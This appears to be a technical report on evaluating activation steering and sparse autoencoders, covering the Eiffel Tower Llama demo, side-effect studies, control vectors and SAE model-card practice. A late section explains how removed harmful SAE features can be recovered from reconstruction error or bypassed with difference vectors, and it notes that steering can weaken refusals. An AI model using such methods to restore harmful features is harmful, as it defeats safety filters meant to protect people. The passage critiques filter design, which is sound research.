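For the final test, Louapre generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 400 prompts. He compared the steered model with the unsteered model given a system prompt, which Hugging Face published in full. The system prompt required a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response, whatever the topic.

The steered model's average scores were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. The prompted model scored 1.55 for fluency. Much of this fluency gap came from repetition. In the steered answers, 27% of the three-word sequences were repeats, and Louapre regards more than about 20% as a problem in short answers.

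To combine the three ratings he used the harmonic mean, as AxBench does. On this measure the steered model scored 0.44 out of 2 and the prompted model 1.67. This gap is not noise. A score between 0 and 2 cannot have a standard deviation above 1, so with 400 answers in each group any difference over 0.14 would count as significant, and this one is 1.23. A few sentences of instruction did far better than an SAE, a search for features and a sweep of coefficients. (Louapre does note that the prompted model mentioned the tower as though it had to tick a box.)

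### How the averages hide the failures

The figure of 0.44 looks wrong at first. The harmonic mean of three scores is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and for the steered model's averages that gives

3 / (1/1.03 + 1/1.35 + 1/0.78) = 3 / (0.97 + 0.74 + 1.28) ≈ 1.0

This is more than twice the published score. Both numbers are correct, but they come from doing the same two steps in a different order. Louapre took the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings first and then averaged over the answers. With ratings of 0, 1 or 2, one answer can only get five values:

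| An answer's three ratings, in any order | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|
| At least one 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

Suppose half of a model's answers are garbled text about the tower, rated 2, 0 and 0, and the other half are good answers that never mention it, rated 0, 2 and 2. Each of the three ratings averages 1, so the harmonic mean of the averages is also 1, even though no answer does what the developer wanted. Calculating the harmonic mean for each answer first, and then averaging the results, gives 0.

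The average score of 0.44 in the table also limits how many answers could have scored zero on one or more measures. An answer without a zero scores at least 1, so at most 44% of the answers avoided one. At least 56%, or 224 of the 400, therefore scored zero on at least one measure. The share could be as high as 78% if every other answer was perfect. By the same reasoning, no more than about 17% of the prompted model's answers had a zero.

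Near the end of the article, Louapre mentions that about 20% of prompts scored zero on at least one measure. He cannot mean this version, because its score would then be at least 0.8. Presumably he means one of the improved versions described below, but he does not say which.

A card for a steered model should therefore give the share of answers that fail on at least one measure, alongside the averages and for a named version. Users receive answers one at a time and want to know how often an answer is on topic, responsive and readable all at once, which they can't work out from three separate averages. It would also help to report which measure failed. The fluency average of 0.78 implies that at least 22% of the steered answers scored zero for fluency, but the other failures could be more garbled text or ordinary answers that don't mention the tower. A developer would steer less to fix the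 garbled text and more to fix the ordinary answers.

### Clamping, decoding settings and more features

Louapre then tried to improve the model, first by replacing addition with clamping at the same strength, so that a recent mention of the tower could not push the feature even higher. Clamping raised the concept score without harming the other two scores. Louapre suggests that clamping may also counteract other features that suppress the tower when it becomes too prominent, but he did not test this.

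Next he lowered the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, from the sweep's 1.0 to 0.5. He also added a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the score of any token the model has already used. Repetition fell and fluency rose, and the concept appeared no less strongly. Because he changed both settings together, the results don't show which one helped. His charts also have only one bar for the prompted model, so they don't show whether the same settings would have improved it.

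Finally, Louapre steered with several features at once, in case raising only one had put the model in an unnatural state. He kept the eight Eiffel Tower features in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23 and dropped those in earlier and later layers. Even ten values for each of eight coefficients would give 100 million combinations, so he used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next. The harmonic mean was an awkward target because an answer that just misses on one measure gets the same zero as gibberish. He therefore added a small penalty for repetition, and for text that was too likely or too unlikely under the unsteered model, so that the search could still compare settings when the score was zero.

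Steering with multiple features brought only a marginal gain. With either two or eight features, fluency and instruction following improved, but the concept score fell slightly. The search may have missed the best settings, or the features may have been redundant. Several of the same texts appear among the strongest examples for the features in layers 15 and 19, which suggests redundancy.

Louapre presents all of these later results as bar charts, without giving the scores in the text. He also chose between addition and clamping using the same 400 prompts as the final test. This probably inflated the chosen version's scores only slightly, because there were so few versions to choose from. The missing scores matter more to a user, because the worst version of the model has the fullest documentation.

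### Why the score is not comparable with AxBench

Louapre undertook the project partly because Golden Gate Claude seemed to contradict the results of *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark from which he took his three ratings. *AXBENCH* compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, towards 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. SAE steering averaged 0.165 out of 2, compared with 0.239 for a vector made by subtracting one average activation from another and 0.894 for prompting.

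Louapre's 0.44 is 2.7 times the AxBench score for SAEs, and he describes his results as more encouraging, but he notes that the scores are not directly comparable because the models, SAEs and concepts all differ. The difference in concepts may matter most. Louapre picked a famous landmark and checked by hand that the feature fitted it. Wu and colleagues sampled automatically generated labels, including "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", which is much harder to work into an answer to an unrelated question, such as one about private schools.

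The procedures also differ. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge and stopped each answer at 128 tokens, a quarter of Louapre's limit. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths, then tested it on five others. For their prompting baseline, a language model wrote a new prompt for each concept.

Prompting also scored much higher in Louapre's test than in AxBench (1.67 against 0.894), which suggests that his test was easier or his judge more generous. SAE steering scored about 26% as high as prompting in Louapre's test and 18% as high in AxBench. This crude correction removes most of the apparent improvement.

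Louapre's result is evidence about whether careful work can make one well-chosen feature steer a small model, but someone who plans to search a large dictionary by label and steer with whatever comes up should expect a result closer to AxBench's. Wu and colleagues blame part of AxBench's low score on the labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. When they instead chose features by how well each one detected the concept in a set of examples, the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

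The studies reached opposite conclusions about clamping. Wu and colleagues scored it at 0.088, about half the score for addition, although the difference was small in the later of the two layers they tested in the larger model (0.120 against 0.140). Louapre suggests that the models or the concepts may explain the disagreement. The two studies may also have clamped different quantities. Hugging Face's published code for the demonstration measures an activation's component along the steering direction, removes it and adds the chosen amount, whereas Wu and colleagues start from the value that the SAE's encoder gives the feature.

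The earlier coffee example shows the difference. The sentence about a meeting has the activation (2, 1), which gives it a coffee score of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder gives the coffee feature a value of 0. If we clamp to 7 with the Hugging Face code, we add 5 units of the direction and get (5, 5), with a coffee score of 7. With the AxBench method, we add 7 units and get (6.2, 6.6), with a score of 9. A card should include the formula, because "clamped to 7" could describe either result.

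Wu and colleagues also decided against a repetition penalty, because they wanted to test models as people normally use them. Either choice is reasonable, but a penalty hides repetition, one of the main ways steering fails, so users need to know whether a score depends on it.

### What visitors to the demonstration get

Anyone can chat with the model through *eiffel-tower-llama-demo* on Hugging Face. In December 2025, the demo's public file list contained a 424-byte README (about 70 words) and no separate model card or results file. The chat page's code is 5.4 kilobytes, which could hold a short notice but not much of the article. Visitors have to read the article for the scores, the workable range and the comparison with prompting.

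The 0.44 figure may not describe the model used in the demonstration. The demonstration's file of steering vectors is 135 kilobytes. Eight vectors of 4,096 numbers, the length of an activation in this model, would take 131 kilobytes at four bytes per number. This suggests the demonstration uses the eight-feature version, while the 0.44 figure is for the version with one feature and no clamping.

Developers who reuse the code could make a similar mistake. The function that generates answers has clamping and the repetition penalty switched off by default, and the demonstration's settings are in a separate file, so a developer who copies only the function gets neither improvement. The code also accepts coefficients in two units, depending on an option that multiplies the coefficient by the layer number. A coefficient of 0.57 in layer 15 means about 8.5 with the option on, but would do almost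 nothing with it off.

AI Weirdness' *Get working on your April Fools Eiffel Tower* describes one user's experience with the model. The model brought up the tower most in response to open-ended requests, such as those for pranks or pickup lines. Some answers were garbled, and others looked normal and didn't mention the tower, which is broadly consistent with the test scores. The post calls the feature a "neuron", which is an easy mistake to make, but an SAE feature is a direction that usually involves many neurons.

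The blogger's examples also include factual errors, which Louapre's three ratings did not measure. Asked about its physical form, the model gave a height of about 50 metres, when the real tower is about 330 metres tall. It also described the Golden Gate Bridge's towers as 75 metres high and taller than the Eiffel Tower. The unsteered model might make such mistakes too, so finding out how much the steering contributes would require testing both versions.

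### A model card for the Eiffel Tower Llama

The card below was written for this reference and is not a Hugging Face document. It covers the version with the most complete published figures, which steers with one feature and no clamping. It omits the improved versions because their scores appear only in charts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with steering, by David Louapre of Hugging Face, November 2025 |
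| Layer and feature | Output of layer 15; feature 21576 in Andy Arditi's SAE of 131,072 features; added at every token, including the user's prompt |
| Coefficient | 8.5, measured as the length of the added vector; a little over half the length of a typical activation in that layer, and 1.8 times the feature's highest recorded activation |
| Workable range | About 7 to 9 on average; little effect below 5 and mostly gibberish well above 10; varies with the prompt |
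| Decoding settings | Up to 512 tokens, no repetition penalty; temperature 1.0 in the tuning sweep, not stated for the final test |
| Intended use | Demonstrating and studying SAE steering |
| Unsuitable uses | Anything that needs dependable or factual answers, including facts about the Eiffel Tower |
| Evaluation | 400 AlpacaEval instructions, with GPT-OSS as the judge |
| Results, out of 2 | Concept 1.03, instruction following 1.35, fluency 0.78; average of the answers' harmonic means 0.44, against 1.67 for a system prompt |
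| Failure rate | Between 56% and 78% of answers scored zero on at least one measure (calculated from the 0.44, not counted) |
| Causal claim | Adding this direction makes the model refer to the tower more often on prompts like these; the tests do not show whether the unsteered model relies on it |
| Not tested | Truth of the answers, refusal of harmful requests, general ability, other languages, long conversations, other concepts, agreement between the judge and human raters |

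## Experiments on what steering changes besides its target

The card for the Eiffel Tower Llama ends with a list of things nobody tested, including general ability, refusal of harmful requests and other languages. Three studies from the second half of 2026 show what such tests usually find and how many questions a developer needs to get informative results.

### The trade-off between effect and damage

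In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, using their SteerScope test suite. The methods included SAE features, average-difference vectors and several kinds of trained intervention, with prompting and fine-tuning for comparison. Nearly all steered towards the same 500 concepts.

The main score was AxBench's concept rating, and eleven other scores measured side effects. One measured fluency, and five measured ability: general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, staying on topic and following instructions that a program can check. The other five covered answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, two kinds of social bias, and repetition of common falsehoods. The team expressed each change as a share of that test's range and averaged the eleven changes.

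No activation method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. The trained method A-PSR, which adjusts its strength to each token, raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30, but its average damage was 0.12, or 12% of each test's range. A-PSR beat prompting on the combined AxBench score, so a developer who looked only at the three judge ratings would have concluded that A-PSR was the better method.

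SAE features did much worse than prompting. In a comparison on 50 concepts with the larger model, they raised the concept score by 0.20 but lowered relevance by 0.30 and fluency by 0.23. Prompting raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.04 each.

Some methods reach higher concept scores than prompting, but they do more damage. Prompting's advantage also depends slightly on which side effects matter. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings of the eleven tests, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method had both a stronger effect and less damage than prompting. When they concentrated the weight on a few tests, the figure dropped to 89% for the small model and 92% for the large one.

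An average over eleven tests can also hide a serious failure. If steering made a model answer 24% of harmful requests instead of 2%, the average would rise by only 0.02. A card should therefore list the scores separately.

The documentation should also name the language. On the smaller model, average-difference vectors raised the concept score by 0.31 in English and by the same amount across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others.

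### Effects on other behaviours

Steering can change a model's manner without changing its test scores. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They listed 67 behaviours, such as empathy, thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, and built a steering vector for each. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed their target behaviour.

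For each vector, the team generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, with four samples at each strength. The prompts included vague requests, coding problems, messages from angry customers and borderline-harmful questions. A judge model rated every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The team measured each side effect as the change in a behaviour's rating over the range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent.

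Side effects were common, with 33% to 50% of the pairs showing a statistically clear one, depending on the model. That is 22 to 33 unintended changes per vector. Most were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were larger. For example, Gemma 3 4B's rating for initiative rose by 1.09 points when it was steered towards explaining policies clearly. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern of answers becoming more elaborate or more terse.

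Measuring how similar two steering vectors are can't, in general, replace testing their side effects. Similarity is the same in both directions, but steering with vector A often affects behaviour B differently from how steering with vector B affects behaviour A. On Gemma 3 4B, the thoroughness vector made the model admit more uncertainty, while the vector for admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with clear effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs, and the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Steering for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, and similarity to the model's refusal direction did not reliably predict the effect on refusal.

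Ong and colleagues' own forecast works better, and needs only about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers. From these they train a probe r for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's rating from the activations at a later layer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. The forecast for steering with vector v is then

(W·v)·r

A positive forecast means the behaviour should increase. Among the tenth of cases with the largest forecasts, the sign was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But plain similarity was right in 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, so the gain in sign accuracy is slight. The top tenth of forecasts also contained only about a fifth of the largest real effects. A developer could use such a forecast to decide what to test first, but it is too weak to report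 on a card as a result.

The size of a side effect is easier to anticipate. The behaviour being measured explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while the behaviour being steered explained only 5% to 15%. So the same shortlist of sensitive behaviours, such as initiative and giving examples, could be used for many releases.

The ratings should be treated with some caution. A second judge model ranked answers much as the first did (a correlation of 0.93), but when one author rated samples for 15 behaviours, the judge met the team's standard for agreement with those ratings on only four.

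### Choosing a strength and confirming it

If damage grows with steering strength, a developer can set a limit on the damage and use the strongest steering that stays within it. Raj (2026) tried this in *How Far Can You Steer?* on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering each towards and away from seven behaviours, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. The behaviours included flattery (agreeing with whatever the user thinks), refusal and making things up.

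Raj used one part of the data to build average-difference vectors from pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite, and a second part to choose the layer. Raj then tried strengths from −2 to 2 and kept the one with the largest effect that lowered scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science and common sense. Finally, Raj fixed these settings and tested them on new questions.

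The intended effects held up almost perfectly. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 points on the data used for choosing and by 12.4 on new data. The limits on damage held up less well:

| Limit on loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new data for both effect and damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
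| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Every setting in the middle column met its limit on the questions used to choose it. A developer who reported only those results would have been wrong about more than a quarter of the settings, even with the 3-point limit.

The failures at 1 point may partly reflect the size of the tests, as Raj acknowledges. To pass, a setting needed more than a small average loss: the lower end of its confidence interval also had to stay within the limit. Suppose that steering changes whether the model is right on a share s of n questions, with as many gains as losses. The true loss is zero, but the margin of error is

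1.96 × √(s/n)

With s = 10% and n = 1,500, the size of Raj's knowledge test, this is 1.6 points, so a harmless setting would fail a 1-point limit. A 1-point limit would require about 3,800 questions, and a 3-point limit about 430.

Abilities outside the three tests had no such protection. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on written-out arithmetic problems fell by 10.2 points on average, but with 64 problems per setting, only 14 of the 56 drops were statistically clear. When the models wrote free answers instead of choosing between two, steering for and against flattery still worked as intended, but steering towards refusal did not increase refusals, and Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to stop writing within 4,096 tokens.

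### Control vectors

None of these tests shows why a steered model changed. The change may depend on the concept the vector represents, or any vector of that size may have the same effect. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by also steering the model with control vectors of the same size.

Suppose a vector of length 5 should stop a model from agreeing with users' false claims. The unsteered model agrees with 60% of them and the steered model with 40%. The developer then draws 20 random directions, scales each to length 5 and repeats the test. These are two possible outcomes:

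| | Unsteered | Steered | Random vectors, average | Random vectors, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 60% | 40% | 59% | 55–63% |
| Outcome B | 60% | 40% | 43% | 37–48% |

In outcome A, adding any vector of this size accounts for 1 of the 20 points, and the other 19 depend on the vector's direction. In outcome B, it accounts for 17 points, and at least one random vector outperformed the real one. This could happen if steering simply garbled the model's answers, since garbled answers don't express agreement.

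Something close to outcome B has occurred in practice. The abstract of *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering reduced cognitive biases, such as favouring the first option in a list, by 26–32%. The paper later notes that random directions reduced bias too, and that the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Vectors built for one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. The reduction is real, but there is little evidence that the vectors represent the biases they are named after.

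Random vectors of equal length are the simplest control, but they can be too weak a comparison because later layers may respond strongly to the steering vector and hardly at all to most random directions. A stricter control changes next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability before steering and q its probability after.

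For example, suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. The steering vector changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, a divergence of 0.020. A random vector of equal length changes them to 0.52 and 0.48, a divergence of 0.0008. For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the vector's length, so the random vector must be about five times longer to produce the same divergence. Raj matched the divergences on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours, and accepted a random vector when its divergence was within 10% of the steering vector's.

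For the remaining control, Raj rebuilt each vector from the same pairs of texts after shuffling the labels, so that the "positive" and "negative" answers switched places in about half the pairs. This keeps the texts and the procedure the same and is meant to remove the concept, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose three pairs have differences of (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), which average to (3, 0). Swapping the third pair changes the average to (1, 0), and scaling that to the original length gives (3, 0), so the control is identical to the vector it was meant to test.

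*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this problem on a vector against flattery in Qwen3-14B. The paper compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Only four of 320 had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.8.

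Raj drew 20 control vectors of each kind for each of the 109 distinct settings. The real vectors' average effect was 12.4 points, and the controls' averages were close to zero on every model. This rules out a general effect of pushing the model, but individual controls could still have large effects, because a control is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and such effects cancel in an average. A more informative measure is how often the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its own controls. Adding up Raj's results for the four models gives 105 of 109 settings for equal length, 92 for equal disturbance and 79 for shuffled labels. The last figure is probably lower partly because some shuffled vectors were near copies of the real one.

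Random control vectors do not always have near-zero effects, however. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, random vectors with matched disturbance produced on average 26.5% of the real vector's effect. Vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of it. A larger effect than random vectors therefore shows that the direction matters, but many other directions may work nearly as well.

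One random vector is too few for a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a steering experiment in which a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 points at twice that strength, and describes this as a limited control.

Reversing the vector is an easy check to add. If the effect reverses too, a general disturbance cannot explain it. One of Raj's free-text results looks doubtful by this standard. Steering towards making things up raised the judge's score from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4, and so did steering away from it. Raj ran the control vectors only on the two-choice questions, where the effect did depend on the direction of steering.

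### What a small release can afford to test

Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers per model. The answers for each of the six prompt sets took 12 to 17 hours to generate on one data-centre GPU and about 18 hours to score, for a total of roughly 200 GPU-hours per model. Few small projects would use that much compute on a demonstration, but the total is high mostly because the team tested 67 vectors. A release with one vector needs one row of the table, which takes 1,920 answers and about three GPU-hours. The team's code release includes the rating instructions.

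Running SteerScope on a single concept also takes little compute, at 310 test items per steering strength, but the results would be too imprecise to mean much. It uses only 20 knowledge questions per concept and gets its precision by averaging over hundreds of concepts. A model that answers 10 of 20 questions correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 28% to 72%. The developer of one steered model needs fewer tests with more questions in each.

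A minimum set for such a release could look like this:

| Test | Size | What a good result would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, with the share of failed answers | 400 | A failure rate more than 5 points from the measured one |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 500 | A loss of more than about 3 points |
| Written-out arithmetic problems | 200 | A loss of more than about 6 points |
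| Harmful requests | 100 | A rate of harmful answers above 3%, if there were none |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 100 | A rate of needless refusals above 3%, if there were none |
| 20 random vectors of equal length | 50 ordinary prompts each | A similar effect from any push of this size |

The two loss figures come from the formula above and assume that steering changes the result on 10% of the knowledge questions and 20% of the arithmetic problems. The developer should also run the unsteered model on the same items, and run it with a system prompt on the ordinary ones. The total is about 3,000 written answers, which would take about two GPU-hours to generate at the speed Ong and colleagues report. The judge can also rate the 400 ordinary answers for a few sensitive behaviours, which requires no new answers.

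The developer has to fix the layer and strength before running these tests. If a bad result leads the developer to choose a weaker setting, they have to test it on new questions. If the release is for speakers of several languages, they have to run the ordinary prompts in each language. Controls with shuffled labels or matched disturbance can wait unless the card claims that the vector represents the concept.

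A clean run would support the claim "No loss above 3 points on 500 English multiple-choice questions" on the card. "General ability preserved" would be too broad, because the result may not extend to other abilities, such as arithmetic.

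## Gemma Scope 2, Goodfire and Qwen-Scope: what three sparse autoencoder releases tell their users

The tests in the last section suit a developer who releases a single steering vector, but an SAE contains thousands or millions of them. One set of SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team has 131,072 features for each of 48 layers, or about 6.3 million in total. At two GPU-hours per feature, the minimum tests would take more than 12 million GPU-hours. Nobody will run them, so users depend on the card for some idea of how far they can trust an untested feature.

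Publishers have used the card in very different ways. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for two of Meta's Llama models in January 2025, after removing features it considered toxic. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a much larger set for the Gemma 3 models, in December 2025, with cards that mostly explain where the files are. Qwen (2026) released Qwen-Scope in April 2026 and attached a list of forbidden uses.

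### Four cards, field by field

The table compares four cards, one from each release. The card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* covers the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3, Goodfire's covers Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen's covers Qwen3-30B-A3B. The fourth is from *REINS-SAE* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller release of SAEs trained on two small Qwen models for experiments on strengthening refusals.

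| Field | Gemma Scope 2 | Goodfire | Qwen-Scope | REINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and layers | All layers, four of them in more detail; one example names the wrong model | Layer 50 | All 48 layers | All layers of both models |
| Intended use | None | Research, steering, safeguards against jailbreaks, classification | Steering, analysing test sets, sorting and generating data, training | Feature analysis, repeating the paper's experiments |
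| Training data | None | LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations | None | Three named datasets, with the amount from each |
| Quality | None | Average number of active features only | None | Reconstruction error, share of dead features |
| Feature labels | Link to Neuronpedia | Through Goodfire's own software | None | None |
| Limits | None | None | None | Two sentences |
| Harmful uses | None | "Toxic" features removed; access by email | Prohibited | None |
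| Contact | A named researcher | A company address | None | None |

The row for model and layers is the only one in which every card has an entry that a user could act on, and Google's entry in that row contains a mistake.

### What Google left to other pages

The Gemma Scope 2 card has good guidance on which file to choose. The SAEs differ in width (the number of features) and in L0, the average number of features active on a token. Google recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and a medium L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks.

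In August 2026, though, the card still described the SAEs in one folder as trained on "gemma-v3-270m-pt", the pretrained version of a model about 15 times smaller. The sample code tries to load layer 12 from that folder. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper, lists layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for this folder's model and layer 12 for the 270M model. A mirrored copy of Google's card for the 1-billion-parameter model has the same sentence and code. Google probably wrote one card for the smallest model and copied it.

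The wrong size is fairly harmless, because the two models' activations have different lengths and the code would stop. The "pt" error is more dangerous, because a user who corrects only the size and loads the pretrained 4B model gets no error message. That model's activations are as long as the chat version's, and the results would even look sensible, since McDougall and colleagues made each chat SAE by training a pretrained one a little further.

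The fields missing from the card are on other pages. Google DeepMind's blog post suggests using the tools to debug models, audit AI agents, study refusals and develop safeguards against jailbreaks, hallucinations and flattery. Google's documentation page *Gemma Scope* lists similar uses. The research team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives better advice than the card on choosing a tool. It recommends residual-stream SAEs for steering and for finding features linked to a behaviour, and transcoders for tracing a computation through several layers. Transcoders are networks that imitate one part of a layer instead of rebuilding its activations.

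In the same post, the team says it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it still hopes the release will be useful. Someone about to spend a year building on these files would want to know that, but might miss it by going straight to the download page.

McDougall and colleagues also acknowledge limitations, in four sentences that Google could have copied from its own paper into the limits field. They write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. They note that SAEs introduce error and completely miss some features that wider SAEs find, and ask how much this matters in practice. They also ask how robust claims about the meaning of features are, and whether SAEs beat simple baselines on real tasks.

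### Reconstruction scores and meaning

To measure reconstruction, the paper reports the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild and the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss rises by 0.1, that probability typically falls by about 10%, since e^(−0.1) is 0.905. An SAE can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because it might rebuild most of an activation and lose the small part that the later layers use.

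To test how well automatic labels describe features, McDougall and colleagues gave a language model each label with a shuffled list of texts and asked it to pick out the texts that activate the feature. Labels for rarely firing features scored somewhat better. Like other label scores, these are evidence only of an association between the feature and what its label describes.

A user of the 4B chat model can learn little from these results. The charts of label scores cover the pretrained 1B model, and the team ran its evaluations on pretraining text unless the paper notes otherwise. It is unclear how well the chat SAEs reconstruct activations from actual conversations. The card doesn't mention it, but for one combination of width and L0 in each group, the release includes SAEs trained with different random seeds, so a user can check whether the same feature appears in more than one of them.

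Ding and colleagues' card is about a page long and does better. For the 4B model, the average reconstruction error is 10.98%, and 0.60% of features are dead (they never fire within a window of 10 million tokens). For the 2B model, the figures are 9.52% and 0.33%. Ding and colleagues warn straight after these numbers that they "do not establish the semantics or safety of any individual feature".

The coffee example from the start of the report shows why that warning is right. Two SAEs might share a dictionary with the coffee direction (0.6, 0.8) and the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One might write the activation (4, 4) as 5 parts of the coffee direction and 1 part of (1, 0). The other might use 4 parts each of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both rebuild the activation perfectly with two active features, so they get identical scores for error and L0. But a researcher who reads the features would conclude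 that the text mentions coffee only in the first case.

The REINS card has gaps too. Its average over 32 layers can hide a poorly reconstructed layer, and it doesn't identify the texts used to measure the error. But a user who reads only this card learns roughly how good the reconstruction is and what it can't prove, which is more than they would learn from the three large publishers' cards.

### When the SAE and the model don't match

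Qwen trained the SAEs for six of its seven models on the base version, before any training to follow instructions or chat, but most people use the post-trained versions. Qwen says in one sentence on the card that using a base-trained SAE on a post-trained model is reasonable in most situations, and gives no figures.

The claim is plausible. McDougall and colleagues cite their team's earlier finding that base-trained SAEs usually transfer well, although they still trained a separate chat version of every SAE in their release. Qwen's technical report, *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has some indirect evidence. Amplifying a feature linked to repetition made Qwen3-8B repeat itself more, and suppressing it reduced repetition on prompts that had caused endless repetition.

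Users can't tell from the phrase "most situations" whether theirs is an exception. People often study chat models for behaviours that post-training strengthened, such as refusal. Deng and colleagues cite work suggesting that post-training mainly connects an existing concept of harmful content to refusal. If so, a base-trained SAE may well have features for harmful content but not for its connection to refusal.

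Qwen could settle much of this with little work by running the same thousand conversations through both versions and reporting how much of the activations the SAE fails to rebuild in each. A rise from 10% to 12% would support the card's claim, but a rise to 30% would not. Even a small rise would not show that individual features keep their meaning, for the reason Ding and colleagues give.

### How much Goodfire removed

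Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the company removed about 30% of the features from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% from its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, which Goodfire traces to the chatbot conversations in the training data.

Both figures include dead features, which are no loss to users, so they give little information about the filter. If an SAE had 100,000 features and lost 30,000, the publisher might have removed 29,000 dead features and 1,000 harmful ones, or the reverse. Goodfire also doesn't explain how it identified the harmful features. If it relied on automatic labels, which are often wrong, it will have missed some harmful features and removed some harmless ones.

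The card for the 70B model omits even the 3.5% figure. A useful entry would give the number of harmful features removed, the number in each category and the method used to find them. These details would not help someone misuse the model, and researchers could use them to see what kind of gap to expect in their results.

### What a filter can prevent

Removing a feature from an SAE doesn't remove the concept from the model, because the model's weights stay the same. Anyone who can run the model to steer it can also collect its activations and train another SAE.

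Training an SAE no longer requires a laboratory. Kroonen AI, a small company, trained one on a single layer of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in about four hours on one gaming graphics card, according to its model card *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026). Another model card, *SAE: Gemma-2-2B Layer 12 Residual Stream (v9c)*, describes an SAE that explains 85% of the variance and was trained on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. A full suite like Google's took about 110 petabytes of stored data, but a person who wants one harmful feature needs an SAE for only one layer.

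A user can estimate a deleted direction from the filtered SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose a publisher deletes the coffee feature from the dictionary in the earlier example. The full SAE rebuilt the activation (4.1, 4) as (4, 4), with an error of (0.1, 0). Without the coffee feature, the SAE rebuilds only (1, 0), and the error becomes (3.1, 4). Scaled to a length of 1, that error is (0.61, 0.79), which is almost exactly the deleted direction, (0.6, 0.8). In a real model the error would contain other things, but a user could reduce their effect by averaging the error over many texts on the forbidden subject.

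The user can avoid even that work by building an average-difference vector from harmful and ordinary texts, which requires no SAE. In AxBench, such vectors steered models better than SAE features did.

A filter works better on the hosted service Goodfire first built it for. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists three measures for that service: removing harmful features, filtering what users type and what the model replies, and giving safety researchers access to the removed features on request. Users there can only turn up the features on offer, and the company sees every request. The download lacks the filters on requests and replies, and the remaining protection mostly stops people who browse a list of features and try whatever they find. That may still help, since casual users probably outnumber determined ones.

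### Goodfire's argument that the release adds little risk

Goodfire argued that releasing SAEs for the leading open models of the time did not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. This is the right kind of argument, since a release should be judged by what it adds to a model that anyone can already download. It also implies that the filter was hardly needed for those two risks.

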